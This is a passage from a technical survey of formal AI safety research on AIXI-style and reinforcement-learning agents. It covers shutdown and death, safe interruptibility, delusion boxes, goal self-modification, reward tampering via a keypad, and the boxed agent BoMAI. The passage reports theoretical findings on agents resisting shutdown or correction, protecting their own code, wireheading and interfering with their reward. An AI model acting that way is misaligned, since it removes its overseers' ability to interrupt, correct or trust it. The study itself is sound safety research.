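Turner distinguishes utilities on histories from rewards, but some goals can be expressed as either. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues determined the conditions under which this holds in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories of actions and observations, without reference to any environment.

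They begin with four standard axioms of rational preference:

- The agent can compare any two distributions, even if it is indifferent between them.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing two distributions with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A classical theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern states that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they maximise the expectation of some utility function u. Turning u into rewards is then easy. When a step t follows a history h, the reward is

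r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These differences add up to the utility of the complete history. Every goal that satisfies the four axioms, even one about useless button presses, is therefore a sum of rewards if each reward may depend on the whole history. Computing such a reward may require remembering the entire past.

Usually, a reward depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. It allows them to write

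u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Here h is what comes after t. The first step can make later events matter less, but it can't reverse the agent's preferences between them.

In the box, the goal "make both colours the same" violates this axiom because the agent prefers red to blue after red, and blue to red after blue. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't produce both preferences, but one that depends on the history can, by giving 1 when the second colour matches the first.

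*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) reached a related conclusion about preferences in which the past does not affect the ranking of futures. It shows that a plain sum of rewards may not be enough to express them, and that a second signal, which multiplies later rewards, may also be needed. A plain sum suffices only under an additional axiom of additivity. Bowling and colleagues show that this corresponds to setting γ to 1 at every step.

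Other goals violate the original four axioms. Suppose a taxi must be as fast as possible while keeping its expected crash risk at or below 1 percent. The fast route has a risk of 2 percent and the slow route 1 percent, so the taxi prefers the slow route. Now suppose a coin toss keeps the taxi in the garage half the time, at no risk. The risks fall to 1 and 0.5 percent, so both routes are acceptable and the taxi prefers the fast one. Mixing each route with the same third option, staying in the garage, has reversed the taxi's preference, which the third axiom forbids. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* adds that the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

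The share of goals for which a reward-maximising agent would stay in control also varies with what the reward may depend on. Suppose each colour in the box, and darkness, has an independent random reward, which the agent collects at each of the last two steps. The best plan is then to repeat the better colour or to stay dark, so continuing is best with probability 2/3. If the reward may depend on the whole sequence of screens, the probability can be 4/5 again.

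### Why "most goals" has no direct meaning for AIXI

Turner suggested that giving AIXI a random observation-history goal might be far more dangerous than giving an optimal reinforcement learner a random reward function. But ordinary AIXI has only one goal, to maximise the sum of the rewards in its percepts, so there is no set of goals to relabel. A claim about "most goals" has to become a claim about most environments or most priors. One could vary the goal in Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, which has a utility function instead of rewards.

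One can relabel environments by keeping the observations and changing which of them bring rewards. Suppose exactly one of the box's five screen sequences brings a reward of 1 at the end. This gives five environments, and an agent that knows which one it is in continues in four of them. An agent that learns as AIXI does, but gives each of the five equal weight, is indifferent between stopping and continuing. Stopping and any plan that continues have the same 1/5 probability of bringing the reward, because nothing reveals the right sequence before the end.

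The result changes if the agent can learn in time. Suppose instead that dark, red or blue pays 1 each time it appears in the last two steps, and that the agent considers the three possibilities equally likely. Stopping is worth 2/3. If the agent continues, it can press red first. With probability 1/3 this pays, and the agent presses red again for a total of 2. Otherwise it switches to blue, which pays with probability 1/2. Continuing is therefore worth

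1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1

The agent stays in control because it can act on what it learns. Counting the environments in which continuing is optimal would not have distinguished this case from the previous one.

AIXI also gives simpler environments more weight, and a relabelled environment may need a much longer program. The objection about simplicity therefore applies to environments as well as goals.

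The other option is to count priors, but there are infinitely many universal machines and no agreed way to weight them. With a dogmatic prior of the kind Leike and Hutter constructed, AIXI could stop at the first step, provided it expected some reward afterwards. The box gives an example in which the prior determines whether the agent stops. If the agent is 90 percent sure that the dark screen gives reward, stopping is worth 1.8, while continuing is worth at most 0.2.

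## When does a universal agent avoid its own death?

In the box with an off switch, the agent kept receiving dark screens after it had stopped, so its history kept growing. AIXI's candidate environments also allow the history to end, because their probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies.

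### Death without a state

For an environment ν, a history h and an action a, Martin and colleagues define the measure loss as

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(x | h, a)

where the sum runs over all percepts x. If pressing a button leads to one percept with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.3, the loss is 0.1, and this is the agent's probability of dying at that step. Death means that no percept arrives. Since a policy chooses the next action only after the latest percept, the agent never acts again. This definition needs no list of states, and some semimeasure matches any sequence of death probabilities.

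One can also define death as a permanent condition, much like the shutdown state of an MDP. Once the agent receives a special death percept, it receives that percept at every later step, whatever it does. The designer must choose the reward that comes with this percept. Martin and colleagues prove that if the reward is 0, each policy has the same value under both definitions.

The proof takes an environment with missing probability and assigns that probability to the death percept, leaving everything else unchanged. The value of a policy is a sum over possible futures, in which each reward is multiplied by its discount weight and its probability. The new environment adds only terms that contain the death reward, and these are all 0, so the sum stays the same and an agent that maximises value acts identically in both environments. An agent that plans with semimeasures therefore treats death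 as worth exactly 0, even if nobody intended this.

The result depends on the definition of value. An older definition of AIXI counted only the rewards in futures that never end. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and then the interaction ends, while another gives 0.001 and the interaction continues forever without further reward. Under the older definition, the first action is worth 0, so the agent chooses the second. They introduced a value function that also counts rewards received before an ending, under which the agent chooses the first. Martin and colleagues use this newer definition.

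### Moving the zero point

Suppose an agent knows its environment and receives a reward of 0.1 at every step, with γ = 0.9. It also has a button that ends the interaction. Staying alive is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and pressing the button is worth 0, so the agent doesn't press it. If we subtract 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.9 per step and is worth −9. Pressing the button is still worth 0, so the agent now presses it.

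Martin and colleagues prove two general results about AIμ, the agent that knows the true environment. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids every action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death whenever one is available.

Adding the same number to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's behaviour. In an interaction that never ends, subtracting 1 from each reward lowers the value of every policy by 10 when γ = 0.9, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the agent can die, a policy loses value only for the steps the agent lives through, so policies that keep it alive longest lose the most. An explicit death percept removes this effect if its reward is shifted by the same amount as the others. In the example, death would then give a reward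 of −1 at every step and have a value of −10, so the agent would prefer to live.

AIXI's rewards usually range from 0 to 1, which makes death the worst possible outcome, but if they range from −1 to 0, death is the best.

Both theorems concern only death that is certain and immediate. An agent with positive rewards may still accept a large risk of death. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but half the time ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the risky reward were 4, the risky policy would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of death at every step.

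Likewise, an agent with negative rewards doesn't always seek a death that is only probable. Suppose the agent that receives −0.9 per step has no button, but can try to end the interaction. The attempt succeeds half the time and brings a reward of −12 when it fails. Trying once is worth ½ × (−12 + 0.9 × (−9)) = −10.05, which is worse than the −9 from carrying on. If rewards can be positive or negative, neither theorem applies. The agent then chooses certain death when everything else it could do is worth less than 0.

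Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Unlike other proposals of this kind, this one doesn't require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, which an intelligent agent might find a way around. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that designing a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be a significant challenge. The theorem supports the proposal only in part, because it assumes that a certain and immediate death is already available. An agent that first had to find a way to die might do a lot of damage.

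### Why survivors become more confident

AIXI doesn't know its true environment, so it has to estimate the risk of death. Suppose it considers two worlds that produce the same percepts. In the risky world, it dies with probability 10 percent at each step. The safe world, where it never dies, is made by rescaling the risky world's percept probabilities so that they add up to one.

If the agent starts with equal weights, every percept it receives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9. After 20 steps the odds are 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12 to 1. The agent's estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 5 percent to about 1 percent, although the risk is still 10 percent if it is in the risky world.

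Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's odds for a risky true environment over its safe twin never rise, and that they fall each time the agent survives a real risk of death. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from that. AIXI's initial odds depend on the lengths of the programs for the two environments, but they change in the same way.

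This is correct Bayesian reasoning. If 1,000 agents start in each world, after 20 steps all 1,000 are alive in the safe world and about 120 are alive in the risky one. Roughly nine out of ten survivors are therefore correct in thinking they are safe, and the rest have no way to discover their mistake in time.

The mistake can affect what an agent does. Suppose the action with the uncertain risk gives a reward of 1 per step, and a known safe action gives 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the safe action is worth 5. The uncertain one is worth about 4.7 in the risky world and 10 in its safe twin. AIμ would choose the safe action in the risky world. An agent that gives the two worlds equal weight expects about 7.4 from the uncertain action, so it chooses that action, and each step it survives gives it more reason to continue.

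Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death, for the actions it actually takes, tends to zero with probability 1. With a constant risk of 10 percent per step, the probability of living for ever is zero, so no agent reaches this limit. An agent can have a nonzero chance of living for ever only if the true risk also tends to zero, in which case its estimate is right in the limit. AIXI's overconfidence matters during finite lives, such as the first 20 steps in the risky world.

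AIXI can also remain unsure whether an action it has never tried is deadly. In another example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other, jumping off a cliff, is always fatal. AIXI never jumps. The percepts it receives are equally likely whether jumping is deadly or harmless, so they never change the odds between the two. The agent becomes sure that it will survive if it continues as before, but still believes that jumping might kill it.

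Whether this belief protects the agent depends on the rewards. Suppose it thinks a jump is equally likely to kill it or to bring a reward of 1 at every later step. It will stay on the cliff if staying gives more than 0.5 per step, and jump if it gives less. An asymptotically optimal agent would be less protected, because it must keep testing every alternative.

### Missing probability as ignorance

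All these results equate missing probability with death. Wyeth and Hutter call this the mainstream view, but they know of no strong arguments for it. Probability goes missing when one of AIXI's candidate programs stops producing predictions, which may have nothing to do with danger to the agent. Conversely, a program that models a robot's destruction might keep producing percepts, such as black camera images that no action can change, in which case no probability goes missing.

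Wyeth and Hutter suggest interpreting missing probability as ignorance instead. If a model gives the two possible percepts probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the remaining 0.1 might belong to either. The model then represents the set of all probability distributions that give the percepts at least 0.6 and 0.3. The agent chooses between policies by valuing each one under the least favourable distribution in the set. This calculation, called a Choquet integral, assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation of the history.

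If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever. This has the same value as death, so the two interpretations lead to the same behaviour. The interpretations differ in Wyeth and Hutter's environment with the risky action, where the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation is a reward of 1 for ever. This makes the risky policy worth 4/3 instead of 2/3. Rescaling the probabilities, as Solomonoff proposed, makes the policy worth 2.

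| Treatment of missing probability | Value of always playing safe | Value of always taking the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies | 1 | 2/3 |
| The worst possible rewards follow | 1 | 4/3 |
| The agent rescales it away | 1 | 2 |

The agent plays safe only under the death interpretation.

The theorem about negative rewards does not apply under the ignorance interpretation, where the agent avoids missing probability whether rewards are positive or negative. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the worst continuation by 1 per step, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the lowest possible reward was 0 before the subtraction, pressing the button that ended the interaction is now worth −10, and the agent prefers to carry on for −9.

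However, the agent now avoids situations that its models fail to predict, whether or not they would destroy it, which is not self-preservation. If its models predict black images and high rewards after its destruction, it has no reason to avoid being destroyed. The agent's growing belief that it is safe also becomes less troubling, because the same calculation now shows only that models with complete predictions gain weight over models whose predictions stop, and it no longer leaves out agents that died.

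In Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI with a general utility function, the death interpretation requires the designer to assign a utility to every history that ends, as well as to those that continue forever. If this utility is the sum of the rewards so far, the theorems of Martin and colleagues apply. But the designer could instead assign a high utility to ending the interaction once a task is complete, or a very low utility to any ending. Whether the agent avoids death depends on which utilities the designer chooses.

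Some of these utility functions have no equivalent under the ignorance interpretation, because they rate an ending above the worst possible continuation of the history. The usual sum of rewards does this when rewards can be negative. In such cases, a program generally can't approximate the agent's value from below, even if it can approximate the utility function that way. The Choquet integral makes this possible, which is a technical advantage but doesn't show that missing probability represents ignorance.

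Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. Arguably, an agent can't influence what it can't predict and should therefore expect less from it, but this only justifies expecting an average outcome. In the forum post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth adds that he doesn't expect it to be easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful.

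### Learning to ignore interruptions

Operators may want to stop an agent for a while without ending the interaction. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to do this repeatedly without teaching the agent to avoid or seek interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it gets no reward. The robot learns to stay inside, although its designers consider the outside work more important.

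The robot learns this because it treats the interruptions as part of its environment. Orseau and Armstrong instead make them a temporary change to the agent's own policy. After a history h, the agent chooses action a with probability

θₜ I(h) · π′(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h)

Here π is the agent's ordinary policy and π′ is the policy it must follow during an interruption, such as standing still. The function I(h) indicates whether to interrupt, for example because someone has pressed a red button. θₜ is the probability that the agent obeys the button at step t. It must start below 1 and approach 1 over time, because an agent that always obeyed in some situation could never learn what else to do there.

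Any policy can be made interruptible in this way, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, but the interruptions may change what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong therefore call a policy π safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π′, there is a sequence θₜ tending to 1 for which π is asymptotically optimal along the histories that the interrupted agent produces. Optimality is judged on the assumption that no further interruptions will occur. Like asymptotic optimality, safe interruptibility has a strong and a weak version.

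An agent that takes interruptions into account when maximising its reward can fail this test. Suppose the agent can stay in one room for a reward of 0.9 per step or go to a second room for a reward of 1. In the second room it can earn another 1, but an operator may force it to take an action that gives 0. With a discount factor of γ = ½, receiving 1 at every step has a value of 2, and staying in the first room has a value of 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, going to the second room is worth at most 1.75. The agent therefore stays in the first room, where the operator never interrupts it, and its value remains 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum forever.

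Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. When it updates its estimate for an action, it uses the value of the next action that looks best, even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the action that actually follows, so interruptions lower its estimates, and it isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the next action in the update from the agent's ordinary policy. These results require a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions.

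Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the result for Q-learning to any change between the action an agent chooses and the one it carries out, again in finite MDPs. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, instead favour policies that avoid harmful modifications, for instance by disabling an off switch in advance or making the policy look acceptable to an overseer. But damage to a robot's motors also changes its actions, so an agent that ignores every modification will not learn to avoid damaging itself.

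### An interruptible agent for computable environments

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a result for much larger classes of environments than finite MDPs. They ruled out AIXI because it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. They adapted an agent that Lattimore and Hutter had introduced in 2011 for all deterministic computable environments. This agent has a fixed list of models and follows the best policy for the first one that its history has not contradicted. It occasionally explores by taking random actions for about log t steps in a row.

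They proved that the adapted agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense if

θₜ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1)

The agent can only move down its list of models and never passes the true one, so it eventually settles on a model. If this model is false and its policy keeps falling short of the optimum by more than some fixed amount, then some sequence of actions of limited length would show that the model is false. A burst of random actions may contain this sequence by chance, but only if the sequence isn't interrupted.

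The probability of getting through a given number of steps without interruption shrinks as θₜ grows, but very slowly, as a power of 1/log t. Orseau and Armstrong made the bursts more frequent by starting one at step t with a probability of about 1/(2√t) instead of 1/t. The bursts are then frequent enough that the agent eventually completes the necessary sequence and rejects the false model, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled on that model.

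At step 1,000 this agent obeys the button with a probability of about 86 percent, and at step 1,000,000 with about 93 percent. Since the agent decides at random again at every step whether to obey, an operator who keeps pressing will almost always succeed within a few steps. With the original rate of exploration, the probability at step 1,000,000 would be only about 62 percent. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the probability of obeying can grow faster than in their theorem.

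They present the result as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down because this would reduce its expected reward. However, the theorem applies only to deterministic environments and concerns the agent's average behaviour in the limit, so the agent may still act badly for a long time. It also covers only interruptions after which the agent continues to act and learn, so it does not apply to a shutdown that permanently ends the interaction.

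The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will protect the button. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to disable the button just to prevent interruptions, but it may break the button if it is in the way of a more rewarding plan. The scheme assumes that the agent can't rewrite the part of its code that makes it obey.

Orseau and Armstrong point out that an agent should plan for some interruptions rather than be indifferent to them. If operators stop a robot every night at two o'clock, they would like it to bring its current tasks to a convenient point beforehand. The robot would have to do this without resisting the interruption, and Orseau and Armstrong think this may require a completely different solution.

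## What changes when the agent can alter its inputs, its reward or its own code?

Orseau and Armstrong's assumption about their agent's code is a special case of a much broader assumption in the basic formalism, that the environment affects the agent only by sending it percepts and that the agent always follows the same policy in choosing its next action. But a real robot's computer is part of the world, and the robot might damage it or plug itself into a terminal and change its own program.

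Tampering with inputs is easier to represent than changes to the agent's program, which need a new model. An environment may respond to some sequence of actions by sending the highest reward for ever, and the formalism doesn't distinguish a reward that the designers intended from one that the agent obtained by rewiring a sensor.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined both kinds of tampering, using agents modelled on AIXI. They began with a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. One part of each action affects the world, and the other is a program that sets how the box changes the next observation. At first the box passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can program it to show a coin when no coin has dropped.

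They considered four agents that learn and plan in the same way but value different things:

| Agent | What it values | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each percept | Sets every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined on its observations, as early as possible | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
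| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many candidate environments as possible | Does not use it consistently |

Let P be the probability that the reward-seeking agent gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Using the box is worth at least P per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even if a world without a box always pays the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

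P > P · r + (1 − P), which means P > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.5 this threshold is about 0.67, and for r = 0.9 it is about 0.91. The agent may well start trying at a lower P, because the calculation assumes the worst about trying and the best about not trying. If an attempt loses no reward when there is no box, the agent gains by trying however small P is.

The goal-seeking agent halves the value of success for each step of delay. If reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, it uses the delusion box as soon as P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1 percent. This agent has an observation-history goal, and Turner found that most relabelled versions of such goals favour keeping control. But an agent with a delusion box can already produce any observations it likes, so it can keep control of them without much influence over anything else.

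The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because all it can learn from the box's output is what it programmed the box to produce. It needs observations from the world to rule out more environments. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows its environment and expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They compare the reward-seeking agent's use of the box to human drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason. It only has to overwrite the reward, so it can still see the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations, which blinds them.

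### An agent whose only aim is to survive

Nothing in the model described so far can harm a deluded agent. Ring and Orseau's second model puts the agent's program inside the environment, where an imaginary, infinitely fast computer reads and runs it. With each action, the agent also proposes the next version of its program, and the environment returns the version that will run. The environment can therefore delete or replace the agent. After a replacement, the interaction with the world continues with another program choosing the actions, whereas the interaction ends when death is modelled as missing probability.

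Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, which has a utility of 1 at every step where its program is still the original one and 0 at every other step. They argue that the two behave identically under these conditions:

- The agent knows its true environment.
- The only possible replacement for its program is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.
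- The agent's observations have room for everything the world sends, including the true reward, so it can fake its reward without losing information.
- Both agents look equally far ahead.

The reward-seeking agent sets its reward to 1 while its program is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton has replaced it. These rewards equal the survival agent's utilities, so the same actions are best for both agents. Because the box gives the maximum reward whatever the reward-seeking agent does in the world, the agent can use all its other actions to protect its program.

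Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than as theorems. They think this statement has a more general meaning and that the learning agent should behave like the survival agent in the limit, but they do not prove it.

The argument depends on the simpleton not setting the box to 1. If the replacement program did set it to 1, the original agent would expect the same reward after being replaced and would have no reason to resist. It would protect the box and its setting, but not its own program. The agent therefore protects whatever maintains its reward, which includes its own program only if no other program would maintain it.

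The outcome is less clear for the other agents. The goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. The prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to avoid danger, but gathering it leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, since the simpleton would learn nothing for it, but staying intact is not enough to satisfy it. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, its utility function gives no weight to what people want, and it has the same reason to prevent people from changing its program as to prevent accidents.

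### Would an agent change its own goal?

These agents have a reason to use the delusion box because their utilities depend on percepts, which the box can fake. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed that the agent infer a model of the environment from its history and then compute utility from what happens in the model. An agent whose utility depends on coins dropping gains nothing from a false image of a coin if its model identifies the image as false. But the designers have to specify what counts as a coin in a model that the agent has not learned yet, so the proposal requires some assumptions about the environment. It also gives the agent something like a set of states on which its utility depends.

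An agent of this kind could still defeat its designers' purpose by rewriting its utility function to value false images. Hibbard proved that it will not do so if it judges changes to itself by its current utility function and makes only those that are strict improvements. This supports Stephen Omohundro's informal 2008 argument that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goal because the goal is more likely to be achieved if its future self also pursues it.

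In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the conditions more precise. In their model, each action combines an ordinary action with a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A Q-learning program, for instance, changes its table of estimates but follows the same function from histories to actions throughout.

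One of their examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 for every possible history. To add some numbers, suppose that good play has a utility of 0.5 per step, that careless play has 0.1, and that γ is 0.9. After entering the command the agent has no reason to play well, and its play becomes careless from the next step. Whether it enters the command depends on how it calculates value:

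| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming its behaviour will not change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking the change in behaviour into account | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. Everitt and colleagues warn that it may then care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, although they also mention milder outcomes in which it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident. Ignorance can also be useful. Langlois and Everitt found that some agents ignore changes to their actions, and these agents have no reason to prevent people from making such changes.

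The realistic agent does not change its goal, and Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later gives itself also acts optimally by the original utility function throughout the interaction. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so choosing a new policy that acted worse after some percept would lower its expected utility, and an agent following an optimal policy would never do so.

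Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, which is also true of the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent makes at most harmless changes, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Designers therefore don't have to penalize self-modification in the utility function. Such a penalty might also discourage useful changes, such as rewriting the program to run faster.

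This theorem concerns goal preservation, one of the behaviours that instrumental convergence predicts, and it needs neither a list of states nor a count of goals. It holds for every utility function that is a discounted sum of utilities between 0 and 1, each of which may depend on the whole history. But it makes strong assumptions about the agent, which must plan optimally and know in advance what each modification will do. It also requires that the percepts not depend on the modifications themselves.

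The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, not an operator's attempts to change it. Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist correction if its designers discover a mistake in its utility function. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with inputs. The chess agent would not change its goal, but it might alter the chess program to report victories that it had not won. An agent that explores the way Thompson sampling does might remove its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

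Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, recommend the realistic agent's approach as a design principle, which they call current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The value of this principle depends on the goal it preserves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that human preferences are too complex to write down, so any fixed objective about outcomes will be somewhat wrong. Most known failures of this kind are harmless, and people can usually correct the objective. But they argue that when a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed objective, the result tends to be catastrophic.

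### Putting the states back

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, developed a more general model of an agent that the world can change. They add the agent's policy to the events that the environment determines:

πₜ₊₁ = C(πₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Here πₜ is the policy at step t, sₜ the hidden state of the world and aₜ the action. The function C describes how the world alters the policy by means other than percepts, as when a falling rock damages a robot's computer. In realistic planning, the agent predicts the consequences of adopting a policy now, including later changes to it, whereas in ignorant planning it assumes that the policy will never change.

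Everitt and Hutter use the model to define misalignment. The designer has a true utility function over sequences of world states. Since the agent never sees those states, they convert this function into the expected true utility given each history. They define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between that expected utility and the agent's own utility, after rescaling both to mean 0 and mean square 1. If each function assigns 1 to histories with a total probability of one half and −1 to the rest, the misalignment is 0 when they always agree, 1 when they agree half the time and 2 when they never agree.

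The agent in this model works from its history, but the designer's definition of misalignment needs states of the world, because people care about whether a coin has dropped and not only about whether the agent has seen one. Everitt and Hutter allow infinitely many states and don't require anyone to list them for the agent. They have since replaced this report with a paper on reward tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward instead of exploiting a badly chosen reward function.

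### Does the reward stand for anything?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a further argument that applies even if the designers choose the rewards perfectly. It considers an agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. For example, an operator might type a reward into a keypad whenever a room is tidy. The agent can suppose that it gets reward for a tidy room or for whatever number the keypad sends. As long as nobody tampers with the keypad, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so experience doesn't change their relative odds.

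The agent can tell the hypotheses apart by pressing the keys itself. It then receives the number the keypad sends, which confirms that the keypad determines what it receives, and no observation could show the opposite.

Whether the agent tries this depends on its beliefs and on how much it could lose. Suppose it earns 0.8 per step for tidying, with γ = 0.99, so carrying on is worth 80. If the keypad hypothesis is true, pressing the keys will bring a reward of 1 at every step, worth 100. If it is false, the test wastes one step and leaves a value of 79.2. The agent gains by testing once it thinks the hypothesis is more than about 4 percent likely. Ring and Orseau's threshold for the same r is 83 percent, because they allow for the possibility that the agent loses everything by trying.

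The argument that an advanced agent would interfere with its reward rests on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
- It has no strong bias towards the intended goal and against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
- Testing the two hypotheses costs little.
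- If the agent has enough possible actions and nothing in theory rules out interfering with the reward, there is probably a way to do it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably defeat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

The assumption about bias is the main point of dispute. Turner's objection to his own theorem also applies here, since training with reward may produce an agent that has learned to value tidy rooms, or something else, and has no interest in the keypad. Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses whether trained systems really pursue reward. According to Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, the assumption that a way to interfere exists does not hold for simple systems with a restricted set of actions, but internet access could give an advanced system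 many complex actions.

An agent that controlled its reward would still gain by reducing the chance that anyone could take that control away. In an article for The Decoder, the three researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. Their argument rests on plausible premises and is not a theorem about AIXI. A universal prior can favour either hypothesis, depending on the choice of universal machine, and under a dogmatic prior AIXI might never touch the keypad.

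Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also discuss possible remedies and their concerns about each. The remedies include training agents to imitate people, making them averse to risk, and making them myopic, so that they ignore rewards beyond a certain point in the future.

### An agent with no ambitions outside its room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) formally proposes a myopic agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. The interaction is divided into episodes of m steps, and the agent is myopic because it considers only the rewards of the current episode. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are 0.

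The agent can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it can't earn any more reward in that episode, so gaining power outside is useless to it. It still has some reason to influence what happens inside the room, for instance to keep the operator there until the last step, but the episode has a time limit.

The agent also has to believe that outside events don't affect its reward. In some models of the world, the reward might be what a certain memory cell in the computer eventually contains, rather than what the operator types. Under such a model, the agent could gain by persuading the operator to leave the room and get someone to alter that cell. As in the keypad problem, if nobody has ever altered the cell, this model predicts past rewards just as well as the correct one.

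The solution is a prior that penalises memory use during an episode. Each candidate model may use unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take extra cells. With β = ½, 20 extra cells reduce a model's weight by a factor of about a million. The agent plans with the single most probable model instead of a mixture.

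BoMAI learns from a human mentor much as Mentee does, except that the mentor takes over for a whole episode at a time. It has similar guarantees about matching the mentor's reward and eventually no longer needing the mentor, and its predictions become accurate under both its own policy and the mentor's.

The paper's safety result is that the probability of the agent using only "benign" models from some episode onwards tends to 1 as β approaches 0. In a benign model, the current rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's current actions have caused.

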